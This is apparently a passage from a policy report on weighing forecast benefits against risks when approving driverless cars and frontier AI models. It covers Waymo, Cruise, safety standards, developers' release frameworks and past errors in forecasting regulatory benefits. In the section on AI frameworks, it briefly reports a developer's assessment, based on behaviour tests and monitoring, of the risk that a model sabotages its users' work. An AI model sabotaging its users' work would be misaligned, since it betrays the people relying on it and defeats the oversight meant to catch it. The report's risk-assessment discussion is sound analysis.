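The early-release scenario was right about the year in one sense, since Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in 2020. But RAND assumed consumers would buy the cars, and no car that drives itself without supervision is widely on sale at the end of 2026. If uptake rose in a straight line from 2020 to 80 percent in 2060, it would be 12 percent by now. New products usually spread slowly at first, so a few percent is a fairer expectation. Even 1 percent of American mileage would be about 150 times Waymo's current 4 million miles a week.

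The uptake figure was wrong, but it was an input, so the error doesn't discredit the model. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the model estimates what would follow from the user's assumptions and doesn't predict how quickly the cars will spread or improve.

Kalra and Groves's judgement about learning was a forecast, however, and it was too pessimistic for Waymo. By January 2025, after 56.7 million driverless miles, about what Americans drive in nine minutes, the company reported 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo had also learned from simulation and years of testing with safety drivers, neither of which requires selling cars to the public. Other companies may need more miles. Still, Waymo got most of the way to RAND's "nearly perfect" level with a tiny service, which was not one of the policies Kalra and Groves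 compared.

Waymo's path also changes the estimated number of deaths from a delay. Keeping its driverless cars off the road until mid-2026 would directly have caused three or four deaths at most. But if a one-year delay also pushed every later stage back by a year, it would lead to about 37,000 more deaths by 2070, on the rough calculation. Anyone who claims that a delay kills people needs to explain why later growth couldn't catch up.

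### Disputes over the argument

Kalra, one of RAND's own researchers, warned that a backlash against a single crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In TTNews' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Groves, another RAND researcher, suggested that the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years". A halt that long would lead to about as many deaths as RAND's waiting scenario, so the risk of one doesn't justify a 20-year wait, though it could justify a short one. On the rough figures above, a three-year delay would lead to about 112,000 deaths, but would be expected to save lives overall if it cut the chance of a 20-year halt by more than about 22 percentage points.

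The permissive rule is also harder to apply. Over 35 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 390 deaths and cars that are 10 percent safer would cause about 350. That difference is barely large enough to rule out chance, and 35 billion miles is well over 100 times Waymo's total. Injury crashes are more common, so about 100 million miles might be enough to show a 10 percent reduction in those. Either way, the evidence would arrive after the release it was supposed to justify. In 2017, Kalra told the same outlet that no one yet knew how to demonstrate that level of safety.

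Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, objected that claims about lives saved crowd out other ways of making roads safer. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, had predicted that autonomous vehicles would prevent 1.25 million deaths a year, the worldwide total of road deaths. Many of those deaths happen on roads without the markings and signals the cars rely on. Bailey and Erickson preferred roundabouts, barriers and lower speeds, noting that Minnesota's road deaths fell by 40 percent in the ten years after it adopted such an approach. That figure only compares deaths before and after the change, so other causes may have contributed. Waymo replies that society can do both, since private companies pay for most of the work on self-driving cars. That is a good answer about funding, but other safety measures would also reduce the number of deaths left for self-driving cars to prevent.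 If those measures cut deaths by 40 percent, delaying self-driving cars by a year would lead to about 22,000 additional deaths by 2070 instead of 37,000.

A lower total can also hide a shift in who gets hurt. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that society might reject a safety improvement if more cyclists died. This is its reply to what it calls perhaps the strongest argument against research on the ethics of automated vehicles, that their overall benefits outweigh the risks. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines robotaxis that triple pedestrian deaths while their wealthy passengers never die. About 22,600 pedestrians would then die each year in the United States, up from 7,522, while total deaths would fall from about 40,000 to 22,600.

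So far Waymo's record suggests the opposite, with pedestrians and cyclists benefiting at least as much as everyone else. That is good evidence against this worry in Waymo's cities, but it doesn't rule out narrower dangers around school buses, roadworks or emergency scenes, which Koopman calls risk hot spots.

RAND disclosed a possible conflict of interest. During the research, Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles. RAND said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report. The scenarios can be checked independently of this possible conflict. Their main weakness is the length of the wait.

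### Three standards for "safe enough"

How much a benefit forecast can influence an approval depends on the safety standard:

| Standard | What it requires | Can benefits elsewhere excuse a hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Less harm overall than human drivers cause | Yes |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Every known hazard reduced to an acceptable level | Not directly |
| Britain's "careful and competent" standard | Driving at least as safe as a careful and competent person's, and safer roads overall | Only on the second point |

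#### Positive risk balance

A German government ethics commission stated the best-known version of this standard in 2017. It concluded that automated driving is an ethical imperative if the systems cause fewer accidents than human drivers, according to iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre. A forecast of lives saved fits this standard directly because deaths prevented carry the same weight as deaths the system causes.

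But companies usually calculate the balance per mile, which leaves out the effect of extra travel (rebound). Koopman would also count deaths per person, partly because cheap rides could draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are safer than cars. That measure is biased too, because it counts the added risk of newly possible trips but not their benefits.

#### Absence of unreasonable risk

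Car makers and American regulators mostly use this standard. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces it through the industry's technical rules. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a car's electronics, engineers list the hazards, rate each one and reduce it until the remaining risk is acceptable. They base the rating on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could control it, though the last factor is hard to rate when there is no driver. The industry considers the car safe if no single hazard is unreasonable, and ISO 26262 doesn't require anyone to add up the risk from all the hazards.

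Benefits are not a formal factor in this procedure. A car that prevents 100 deaths but has a steering fault that causes one still needs a new steering system. Similarly, despite its low crash rate, Waymo issued a recall because its cars drove into closed freeway lanes. Koopman and Widen found that NHTSA's decisions had not historically considered whether a vehicle reduced risk on balance.

The standard can also miss a problem that positive risk balance would catch. Koopman imagines a city full of robotaxis that all drive like an average 18-year-old. They might crash more often than the current mix of drivers without any specific fault that a regulator could order the company to fix.

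Benefits may still have some influence on which risks count as "unreasonable". ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context according to "valid societal moral concepts", and people accept more risk from an ambulance than from a fairground ride.

#### Careful and competent

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Britain should be better with these vehicles in use "than it would otherwise be". The second aim compares road safety with and without the vehicles, so meeting it requires a benefit forecast.

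A car could meet the first aim without meeting the second. In the invented example from the first section, average drivers had 4 crashes per million miles and sober, attentive ones had 2.5. A car that matched the better group would cut crashes per mile by 37.5 percent, but a 60 percent increase in travel would bring total crashes back to where they started. The Sacramento households travelled 60 percent further when they had a chauffeur.

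The government published draft principles in June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The government considered requiring the cars to be safer than a careful and competent driver, but decided against it for three reasons. Nobody had defined such a standard, the draft UN rules for automated driving also use the careful and competent driver, and the government expected a higher standard to delay the cars "and with that the delivery of expected road safety benefits". The last reason is RAND's argument, but the paper does not estimate the delay or the number of lives that would be lost because of it.

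The government cited Waymo's American crash record and insurance claims as evidence that the cars would bring benefits. It acknowledged that the findings came from one operator and might not apply to others or to Britain. Yet its tenth draft principle says that comparisons with human drivers should come from comparable locations and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. The Waymo data would not meet this principle, because they describe American cities and compare the cars with all drivers. They are reasonable support for the general policy, but a company seeking approval would need evidence that fits the principle more closely.

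The draft contains no numerical target. Early fleets will be too small to show statistically that they meet one, and crash data arrive only after the decision. Officials would instead assess behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The government believes that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers, and that road safety will improve as a result. This belief is a forecast, which can be checked against the yearly report on vehicle performance that the Act requires.

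Another draft principle is that the cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which addresses Koopman's pedestrian example. The final principles are due before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' trade body. The government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until they take effect.

### What a safety case contains

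A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A simplified one might begin with the claim that a driverless taxi poses no unreasonable risk on city streets in Phoenix. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the taxi yields to pedestrians, stops safely if a sensor fails and refuses trips outside its area. Each of these needs test results or other evidence, and reasons to think the evidence is sufficient.

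UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, recommends assessing risks both individually and in total. Koopman and Widen point out that it also gives the company writing the safety case considerable freedom to define "safe". A company could therefore claim in its safety case that its cars will injure fewer people than human drivers, and support the claim with a forecast. The claim would be strong if the cars had already driven the same streets with the same software, and much weaker for a new city or after a major update.

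Waymo keeps its crash statistics separate from its decision to release new software. It says its safety case establishes whether a new version is safe enough before it goes into service, with the aim of ensuring an absence of unreasonable risk. Later crash data serve as a check on that process. This division is sensible because a good average over 271 million miles can hide a dangerous fault in the latest software. Waymo also argues that good results are evidence that the same process will work in new areas. That inference is reasonable between similar cities but was less reliable on freeways.

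In public, Waymo uses the benefit argument, citing RAND's study to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology. The study supports that general point, but its estimate was for cars that were only 10 percent safer at first, while Waymo's reported safety gain is already in the range that RAND treated as the cautious option. A company whose cars were only 10 percent safer would depend much more on RAND's assumptions.

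Koopman proposes minimum requirements that include positive risk balance, defensive driving, no significant shift of risk onto an identifiable group, no unresolved defects and no unjustified breaches of traffic law. A car would have to meet every requirement, so a surplus on one couldn't make up for a failure on another. He acknowledges that this may at first save fewer lives than simply minimising deaths, but believes it would make the public more willing to accept the cars. A regulator who set every threshold very high would in effect be waiting for perfection. To avoid this, Koopman defines most of the thresholds as what a reasonable human driver would do.

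### Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco

On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The state's motor vehicle department had already permitted the cars to drive, and the commission regulated them as a passenger service. Expected benefits were part of the programme from the start, because the goals the commission set in 2020 included protecting passengers, improving transport for disadvantaged communities and reducing emissions.

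The companies presented their cars as an answer to dangerous human driving. Cruise had reported that its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human drivers in comparable conditions. City officials wanted a slower expansion. Emergency crews had reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the count later reached 74. Koopman and Widen note that none of these incidents definitely injured anyone, but that they delayed crews and took attention away from emergencies. Crash statistics would miss most of this harm, because a car can block a fire engine and let a house burn for longer without being in a collision.

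Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer who voted for the expansion, said "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers, and added that he believed in the technology's potential to make roads safer. He described the evidence fairly, but a forecast about the technology in general therefore supported permits for two particular companies, one of which turned out to be much less ready than the other.

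One week later, a Cruise taxi carrying a passenger entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire truck on an emergency call. Cruise halved its fleet at the motor vehicle department's request. On October 2, a Cruise car braked hard but still struck a pedestrian. After stopping, it lost track of her and dragged her as it pulled over to the side of the road.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 75 days after the vote. It said the cars were unsafe for public operation and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The department said Cruise had not initially disclosed the dragging, but Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

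One crash would hardly have changed Cruise's average crash rate, so a regulator that considered only positive risk balance might have let the cars stay on the road. The department acted because it judged the cars' behaviour dangerous and no longer trusted the company's account of it. That trust matters because regulators depend on companies for much of the data behind any claimed benefit.

The episode also tested the forecast that a bad crash could stop the whole technology. The crash stopped Cruise, but Waymo kept its permits, and Waymo's later record supports Reynolds' hopes for the technology much better than Cruise's does.

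### Exemptions and proposed federal rules

The United States has no federal test that every driverless car must pass before release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the safety standards for brakes, mirrors and the like, and states decide who may operate on their roads. Waymo's cars have ordinary controls, so they don't need a federal exemption, but a vehicle with no steering wheel or mirrors may need one.

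NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer from federal safety standards in any 12 months if it finds that the exemption serves the public interest and meets one of four grounds. One ground is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. Another is that the exemption would help develop a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety. The law therefore allows benefits other than safety to count, but limits how much safety can be given up for them.

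In February 2020, NHTSA granted Nuro the first exemption for a self-driving vehicle, using the low-emission ground. The vehicle was a small electric delivery vehicle that carried no people, so it had little need for a windshield or mirrors. Nuro was allowed to deploy up to 5,000 over two years but deployed far fewer. The cap limited the harm a mistaken approval could cause, and the low uptake kept the benefits small.

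Companies have long wanted a higher cap. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would eventually have raised it to 100,000, and a Senate committee approved a bill with a limit of 80,000, but neither became law. A House bill of the same name, introduced in early 2026, proposed 90,000 and would also require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which independent assessors would review companies' safety practices, but later that year the Transportation Department emphasised faster exemptions instead.

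In *Building Trust Through Transparency*, written for the Progressive Policy Institute think tank, Fung, Kilander and Shannon (2026) call for a new federal framework. They open with Waymo's claims of 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes and no fatalities. The reduction in crashes is impressive, but Waymo has driven too few miles for the absence of deaths to be strong evidence, and neither claim is much evidence about other companies. A higher cap would be easier to justify if each company's allowance grew as its own record improved.

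### Benefits in AI developers' frameworks

Developers of general AI models, such as the models behind chatbots and coding agents, largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a framework for risks that could kill many people. All three frameworks mention the benefits of AI, but their rules are mainly about the risks.

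The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before releasing a model that reaches "High" capability in a field such as biology or cyberattacks, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development. This test is close to the standard of absence of unreasonable risk. OpenAI doesn't have to estimate how many people the model would help, and a large benefit in medicine wouldn't formally excuse weak protection against biological weapons.

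Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company similarly reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached certain dangerous capabilities. The first version, from May 2024, acknowledged that safeguards could slow innovation and limit access to useful capabilities, but gave no figures for these effects.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 relies more openly on a comparison with what would otherwise happen. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, the world could end up less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. OpenAI's framework has a narrower clause that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable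 safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

These arguments resemble the second aim of Britain's Act, because they compare a world with the product and a world without it, but they are much harder to test. Britain can count crashes, but nobody can observe how rivals would have behaved if Anthropic had paused. Every developer can also make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, none will stop. The argument could still be true, but the company making the forecast also profits from it.

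Risk reports are a more direct attempt to provide evidence. In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged the risk that the model would sabotage its users' work to be very low but not negligible. It based this judgment on tests of the model's behaviour and abilities and on how the model was monitored. In judging the risk, it did not subtract an estimate of lives the model might save.

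The developers publish their benefit forecasts outside the three frameworks. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that if powerful AI is developed, it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years that follow. None of the frameworks converts such a prediction into an expected number of lives saved by a particular release, so nobody can later check whether the benefits justified the risk.

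### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

The simplest way to combine a benefit forecast with a risk estimate would be to compare expected deaths. Suppose a new model would save 20,000 lives a year, so delaying its release by six months for more testing would result in 10,000 more deaths. The developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model enables an attack that kills 50 million people, and expects the tests to halve that chance. The tests would then prevent 2,500 expected deaths, so releasing the model immediately looks better. If the chance is really 1 in 1,000, they would prevent 25,000, and waiting looks better.

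No developer can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. Waymo can calculate its injury rate because its cars have had many crashes, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. A precise estimate of the benefit doesn't help when the risk could be ten times higher or lower than estimated. The forecast of 20,000 lives saved is probably unreliable too, because few medical AI systems have been shown to reduce deaths.

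A city can also start with 100 robotaxis, watch what happens and remove them if necessary, so an early mistake harms a limited number of people. A developer can get some of the same protection by releasing a model gradually and withdrawing access to it. But it can't recall a model once the public has been able to download its files, and a single successful misuse could cause a catastrophe.

Consent also matters. A patient who takes a risky drug stands to gain from it and can refuse. People killed in a biological attack might never have used the model or benefited from it. This is a larger version of Koopman's example, in which passengers gain and pedestrians die. The lack of consent would be a reason to reject some gambles even if they lowered the expected number of deaths.

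Still, delay can do harm. If a model would save 20,000 people a year, the people it would have saved during six months of testing are as real as accident victims, though harder to identify. People tend to blame regulators for products that kill but rarely for products that arrive late, so regulators may be too cautious unless somebody estimates the harm from waiting. AI could also reduce other catastrophic risks, for instance by speeding up vaccine development. And a delay by one company adds little safety if another releases a similar model the following month.

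The economist Charles Jones modelled this trade-off in *The AI Dilemma* (2023). If AI only raised consumption, the extinction risk worth accepting depended heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people who are already well off. The acceptable risk was much higher if AI also lengthened lives, because people would then be accepting one risk of death to reduce another. Forecasts of medical benefits therefore matter more in this argument than forecasts of economic growth.

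The philosopher Nick Bostrom has reached very different conclusions about delaying technology depending on whose lives he counts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he included all the people who might live in the far future, and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considered only people alive today, who will otherwise die of ageing and disease. He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and found that even a high chance of catastrophe was often worth accepting. But in many of his models the best plan was to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before using it fully, because a short delay at that point could make it much safer while relatively few lives were lost to the wait.

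## How far to discount a new forecast

Driverless cars and AI tools are too new for anyone to know how wrong forecasts of their benefits usually are. But carmakers have been adding safety equipment for decades. Governments often forecast how many lives the equipment would save before making it compulsory, and researchers later estimated what some of it achieved. Those forecasts could serve as a reference class, a group of similar past forecasts whose errors can be used to correct a new one.

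### Air bags, stability control and emergency calls

| Device | Official forecast | Later estimate | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front air bags (US, 1984) | Roughly 4,000 to 9,000 lives a year with air bags in every car | About 2,800 in 2017 | Each air bag did less than expected |
| Electronic stability control (US, 2007) | 5,319 to 9,611 lives a year with it in every vehicle | 1,949 in 2015 | Many vehicles still lacked it |
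| Automatic emergency braking (US, 2024) | At least 360 lives a year | None yet | The rule gave carmakers until 2029 |
| eCall, automatic emergency calls (EU) | 2,500 lives a year with it in every vehicle | No EU figure. In Finland, about 1 life in five years | Few cars had it, and people report most crashes quickly anyway |

In 1984 NHTSA expected an air bag to cut the risk of death for someone not wearing a seat belt by 20 to 40 percent, but it later put the reduction at about 14 percent. Thompson, Segui‐Gomez and Graham (2002), in *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*, tried to rerun the 1984 forecast with 1997 figures, but the old model no longer gave valid results. They put the 1984 assumptions into a newer model instead, and concluded that air bags were less cost-effective than the original figures implied.

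Stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007) credited the rule requiring it with only 1,547 to 2,534 of the lives in the table, because carmakers already planned to fit the system to 71 percent of 2011 models. Crediting the rule with every life saved would have overstated its effect more than threefold, even with a perfect forecast of the technology.

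The estimate for 2015 comes from NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017). The apparent shortfall is large partly because fewer than half of the vehicles on the road had the system in 2014. In 2015, about 7,500 people died in the relevant kinds of single-vehicle crash in vehicles that didn't have it as standard. NHTSA estimated that the system prevents 38 percent of such deaths in cars and 56 percent in light trucks. On those figures, a fully equipped fleet would have saved roughly 4,800 to 6,200 people that year. That is near the bottom of the range forecast in 2007, although it leaves out collisions between vehicles. NHTSA's earlier estimates of the effect were 55 percent for cars, which was too high, and 50 percent for light trucks, which was slightly too low.

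Europe's eCall system phones the emergency services after a serious crash and sends them the car's location. *eCall*, a web page from the EU's space agency, EUSPA, gives a forecast of 2,500 lives saved. Reed (2025) reports in *Spoiler Alert*, written for a British motoring charity, that the European Commission originally wanted the system in all new vehicles by 2009. It became compulsory in 2018, but only for newly approved models. Reed adds that a compulsory feature typically takes 15 to 20 years to reach nearly every car.

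The first estimate of what eCall has achieved comes from Finland. In *Impacts of the eCall System in Finland*, Mesimäki, Sintonen and colleagues (2026) compared the time of each automatic call with the time someone else reported the same crash. They calculated that eCall saved about one life between 2019 and 2023 and will have saved about 10 by 2035.

An earlier Finnish study had forecast that eCall would prevent 3.6 percent of road deaths if every car and van had it. About 840 people died in crashes involving cars or vans in those five years, so the forecast implies about 30 lives saved. But only about 8 percent of Finnish cars had eCall in 2022, which reduces the expected number to about two. Low uptake therefore explains nearly all of the gap between the forecast and the result. The forecast effect per use may also have been too high, since bystanders now report crashes faster. In the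 early 2000s, about 20 percent of emergency calls came more than five minutes after the crash, compared with 15 percent for fatal crashes in the recent data. With only one life saved, though, the remaining difference could easily be chance.

Swedish figures are less encouraging. Trafa (2024), the government's transport analysis agency, found that help took 14.0 minutes to arrive after automatic calls and 11.9 after ordinary ones. Automatic calls may come from more remote places, so this doesn't prove eCall is useless. But in April 2026 CINEA, an EU agency that funds transport projects, described eCall as "saving 2 500+ lives per year", as if the figure had been measured.

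Automatic emergency braking has the most modest forecast in the table. It is fairly well established that cars with it run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without it. But such crashes seldom kill anyone, so preventing half of them saves relatively few lives.

### The review of 47 regulations

*Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), a report by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), compared later estimates with the forecasts for 47 federal rules issued between 1975 and 1996. It called a forecast accurate if the later estimate was within 25 percent of it.

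| | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 18 | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Costs | 12 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Ratio of benefits to costs | 11 | 22 | 14 | 0 |

Twelve of the 18 accurate benefit forecasts were for pesticide bans, where the "benefit" was the reduction in pesticide use, which a ban achieves almost by definition. Of the 26 benefit forecasts that did not involve pesticides, 18 were too high, 6 were accurate and 2 were too low. For three workplace safety rules, the later studies found no benefit.

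OMB included every rule it could find, or that commenters pointed out, that had both a published forecast and a later published estimate. It called this a convenience sample and warned that the cases might not be typical. The cases made up less than a tenth of the major rules of the period. The later figures are also estimates. Hahn, Litan and Malik, who commented on the draft, wanted OMB to explain the shortcomings of those estimates.

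Reviewers still disagree about the ratio of benefits to costs. A team at the research institute Resources for the Future had earlier examined 28 rules and found that forecasters were too optimistic about as often as too pessimistic. OMB pointed out that nine of those forecasts didn't come from US federal agencies, and seven of the nine had been too pessimistic. CPR, a group of academics who favour stronger regulation, objected that agencies routinely overestimate costs. Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Benefits* later described the evidence as mixed. The few studies suggested that agencies overestimated both benefits and costs, but differed on whether they overestimated benefits more. Someone correcting a forecast of lives saved needs only the record on benefits, which is less disputed.

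NHTSA had the best record of the five agencies in the sample. Its rules are also the closest match to self-driving cars:

| NHTSA rule | Benefit delivered for every 100 forecast |
|---|---|
| Third brake light (1983) | 12 |
| Adding a passenger air bag (1984) | 24 |
| Driver's air bag (1984) | 40 |
| Head restraints in light trucks (1989) | 48 |
| Weaker bumper standard (1982) | about 50 |
| Rear shoulder belts (1989) | 110 |
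| Side protection in light trucks (1991) | 200 |
| Reflective tape on heavy trucks (1992) | 200 to 300 |

A good trial can mislead, as it did with the third brake light. When researchers tried the light on taxis in the 1970s, the relevant rear-end crashes fell by about half. NHTSA later put the long-term reduction at about 4 percent, probably because drivers stopped noticing the light once every car had one. The light was still well worth its small cost, and air bags were well worth theirs. OMB noted that even a large forecast error often wouldn't have changed the decision.

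### Correcting a forecast with past errors

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned this kind of comparison into a procedure called reference class forecasting, drawing on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It has three steps:

1. Choose a group of finished projects that resemble the new one.
2. For each, divide the outcome by the forecast, and list the results in order.
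3. Use that list to correct the new forecast, unless there is good evidence that the new project differs from the others.

Across the eight rules above, the median result was about 49% of the forecast. Applied to a new forecast of 1,000 lives saved, that gives 490, with a range from about 120 to 2,500 or more. Eight cases is a very small sample, and two of them come from the same air bag decision. The rules were also compulsory, so buyers couldn't refuse the equipment. The list therefore gives some idea of errors in forecasting the effect per use, but hardly any of errors in forecasting uptake.

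For uptake, Flyvbjerg's own data are more useful. A 2005 paper he wrote with two colleagues compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 transport projects. On average, new railways carried about half the passengers forecast, while new roads carried nearly 10 percent more traffic than forecast. The same correction applied to both would therefore be badly wrong for at least one.

The British Treasury uses a simpler method for public projects, called an adjustment for optimism bias. It relies largely on a 2002 study of 50 large projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. The planner picks the type of project, adds the highest percentage in the Treasury's table for that type, and may reduce it only with evidence that the usual causes of overruns are under control. For equipment and development projects, which include much new technology, the additions to capital cost range from 10 to 200 percent.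 A £10 million project therefore starts at £30 million, and the estimate falls to £20 million if the planner can show that half of the usual causes are under control. A separate adjustment adds up to 54 percent to the time, so a two-year project might become a three-year one. The Treasury also expects planners to allow for optimism about benefits, but its table has no percentages for them.

Critics object to several parts of these methods. The choice of reference class can determine the result, and nobody can say whether a driverless taxi most resembles an air bag, a railway or a piece of software. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction costs, argued that Flyvbjerg measured overruns from early budgets and so counted later changes to a project as forecasting errors. In the Treasury's method, the team that wants the project also makes the case for a smaller adjustment.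 The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, reported in 2013 that over-optimism was still a problem.

The economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau argued in 2013 that selecting projects by their forecasts can make unbiased forecasts look too optimistic. Suppose ten devices would each save 100 lives, and honest forecasters estimate between 50 and 150 for each. If a government funds the device with the highest forecast, it will probably save fewer lives than predicted, even though the forecasts were right on average. A discount based on approved projects is therefore suitable for a project that was chosen over others for its high forecast, but too large for one that has not been through such a selection.

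A known discount also invites gaming. If a regulator halves every company's forecast, a company can double its forecast before submitting it.

### Why one discount is not enough

A forecast of lives saved can be wrong about the effect per use, the uptake and the date, and some of these errors may raise the total while others lower it. The 2013 forecast for American self-driving cars greatly overestimated how many there would be and, if Waymo's cars are representative, underestimated their safety per mile, so halving its total would have corrected neither error.

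The evidence for each part also differs. A trial can measure the effect per use before a product is widely available, but it provides little evidence about sales or how quickly people replace their old cars. The launch date often depends on lawmakers, as it did for eCall.

If a system launches three years late, its share of traffic in 2035 will be lower for that reason alone, so discounting both the launch date and the uptake can easily count the same delay twice. It is better to estimate the launch date first, then how fast the system spreads after launch.

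### AI forecasts that were too low

Discounting every forecast would have failed badly for recent AI capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Todd's own forecast, bolder than most, was that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those in September 2026.

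Company leaders did comparatively well. Todd found that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75 percent.

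The timing of Todd's scoring probably exaggerates the pattern somewhat. If someone forecasts that AI will reach a certain score in 2030 and it does so in 2026, we already know the forecast was too low, but we can't know that a forecast for 2030 was too high until then. Several of the forecasts that missed were for the end of 2026, though, so timing can't explain the whole pattern.

The most relevant finding for benefits is Todd's report that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters expected. If an engineer spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding, AI that makes coding twice as fast saves 10 hours, and AI that makes it 20 times as fast saves only 19.

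Rapid progress is still a good reason to discount forecasts for AI tools less than forecasts for cars. A trial of last year's model may understate the effect of this year's, and existing customers can get the new one without waiting for an old machine to wear out. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Revenue is evidence of uptake, but it doesn't measure what customers gained. A hospital that buys a better sepsis alarm, for instance, benefits only if nurses respond to it.

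### Correcting a forecast of 1,000 lives

Suppose a company forecasts that its self-driving cars will save 1,000 lives a year by 2035. It assumes that 40,000 people a year would otherwise die on the roads, and that the cars will halve the risk per mile without causing extra travel. It also assumes that the cars will launch in 2030 and take over one percentage point of all mileage each year, reaching 5% by 2035. The formula from the first section gives 40,000 × 5% × 50% = 1,000.

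The ranges below are judgements, informed by the cases in this report:

| Factor | Company | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road deaths in 2035 without the cars | 40,000 | 30,000 | 35,000 | 40,000 |
| Launch | 2030 | 2034 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Share of mileage gained each year | 1 point | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 1.2 points |
| Cut in risk per mile | 50% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
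| Extra travel | 0% | 30% | 10% | 0% |

If there were fewer deaths without the cars, the cars would have fewer to prevent. The optimistic cut in risk is close to what Waymo has reported. The pessimistic cut is Waymo's figure reduced by about as much as the forecast for driver's air bags should have been.

With the middle value for every factor, the cars account for 1.5 percent of mileage in 2035 and save about 180 lives. To estimate the range, it is better to give each factor's three values an equal chance and work out all 243 combinations than to use all the pessimistic values or all the optimistic ones. Those extremes would give too wide a range, because all five factors are unlikely to go the same way at once. Across the combinations, the average is about 260 lives saved and the median about 140. Eighty percent of the results lie between roughly zero and 720. About 5 percent reach the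 company's forecast of 1,000, and 11 percent are below zero because extra travel outweighs a small cut in risk.

Judging by the average, the forecast for 2035 deserves a discount of about three quarters. Most of the discount comes from the launch date and the speed of uptake. If the company had instead forecast 1,000 lives a year "once our cars drive 5 percent of miles", the same ranges for the other factors would give an average of about 690, a discount of less than a third. If a large trial had already shown an 80 percent cut in risk, the average for 2035 would rise from 260 to about 510.

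The calculation treats the factors as independent, but a safer car would probably get permits sooner and sell faster, which would make very good and very poor results both more likely. The method isn't new to regulators, since NHTSA included a simulation of this general kind in its 2007 analysis of stability control.

### What to publish with a forecast

Outsiders could do this calculation, and check it later, if the forecaster published:

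1. The number of deaths expected in the target year without the system, including improvements that others would make anyway.
2. The expected cut in risk, the drivers or vehicles used for comparison, and the kinds of road covered.
3. The launch date and the expected share of miles in each following year, so that nobody has to wait until 2035 to notice a shortfall.
4. The expected amount of extra travel, even if it is zero.
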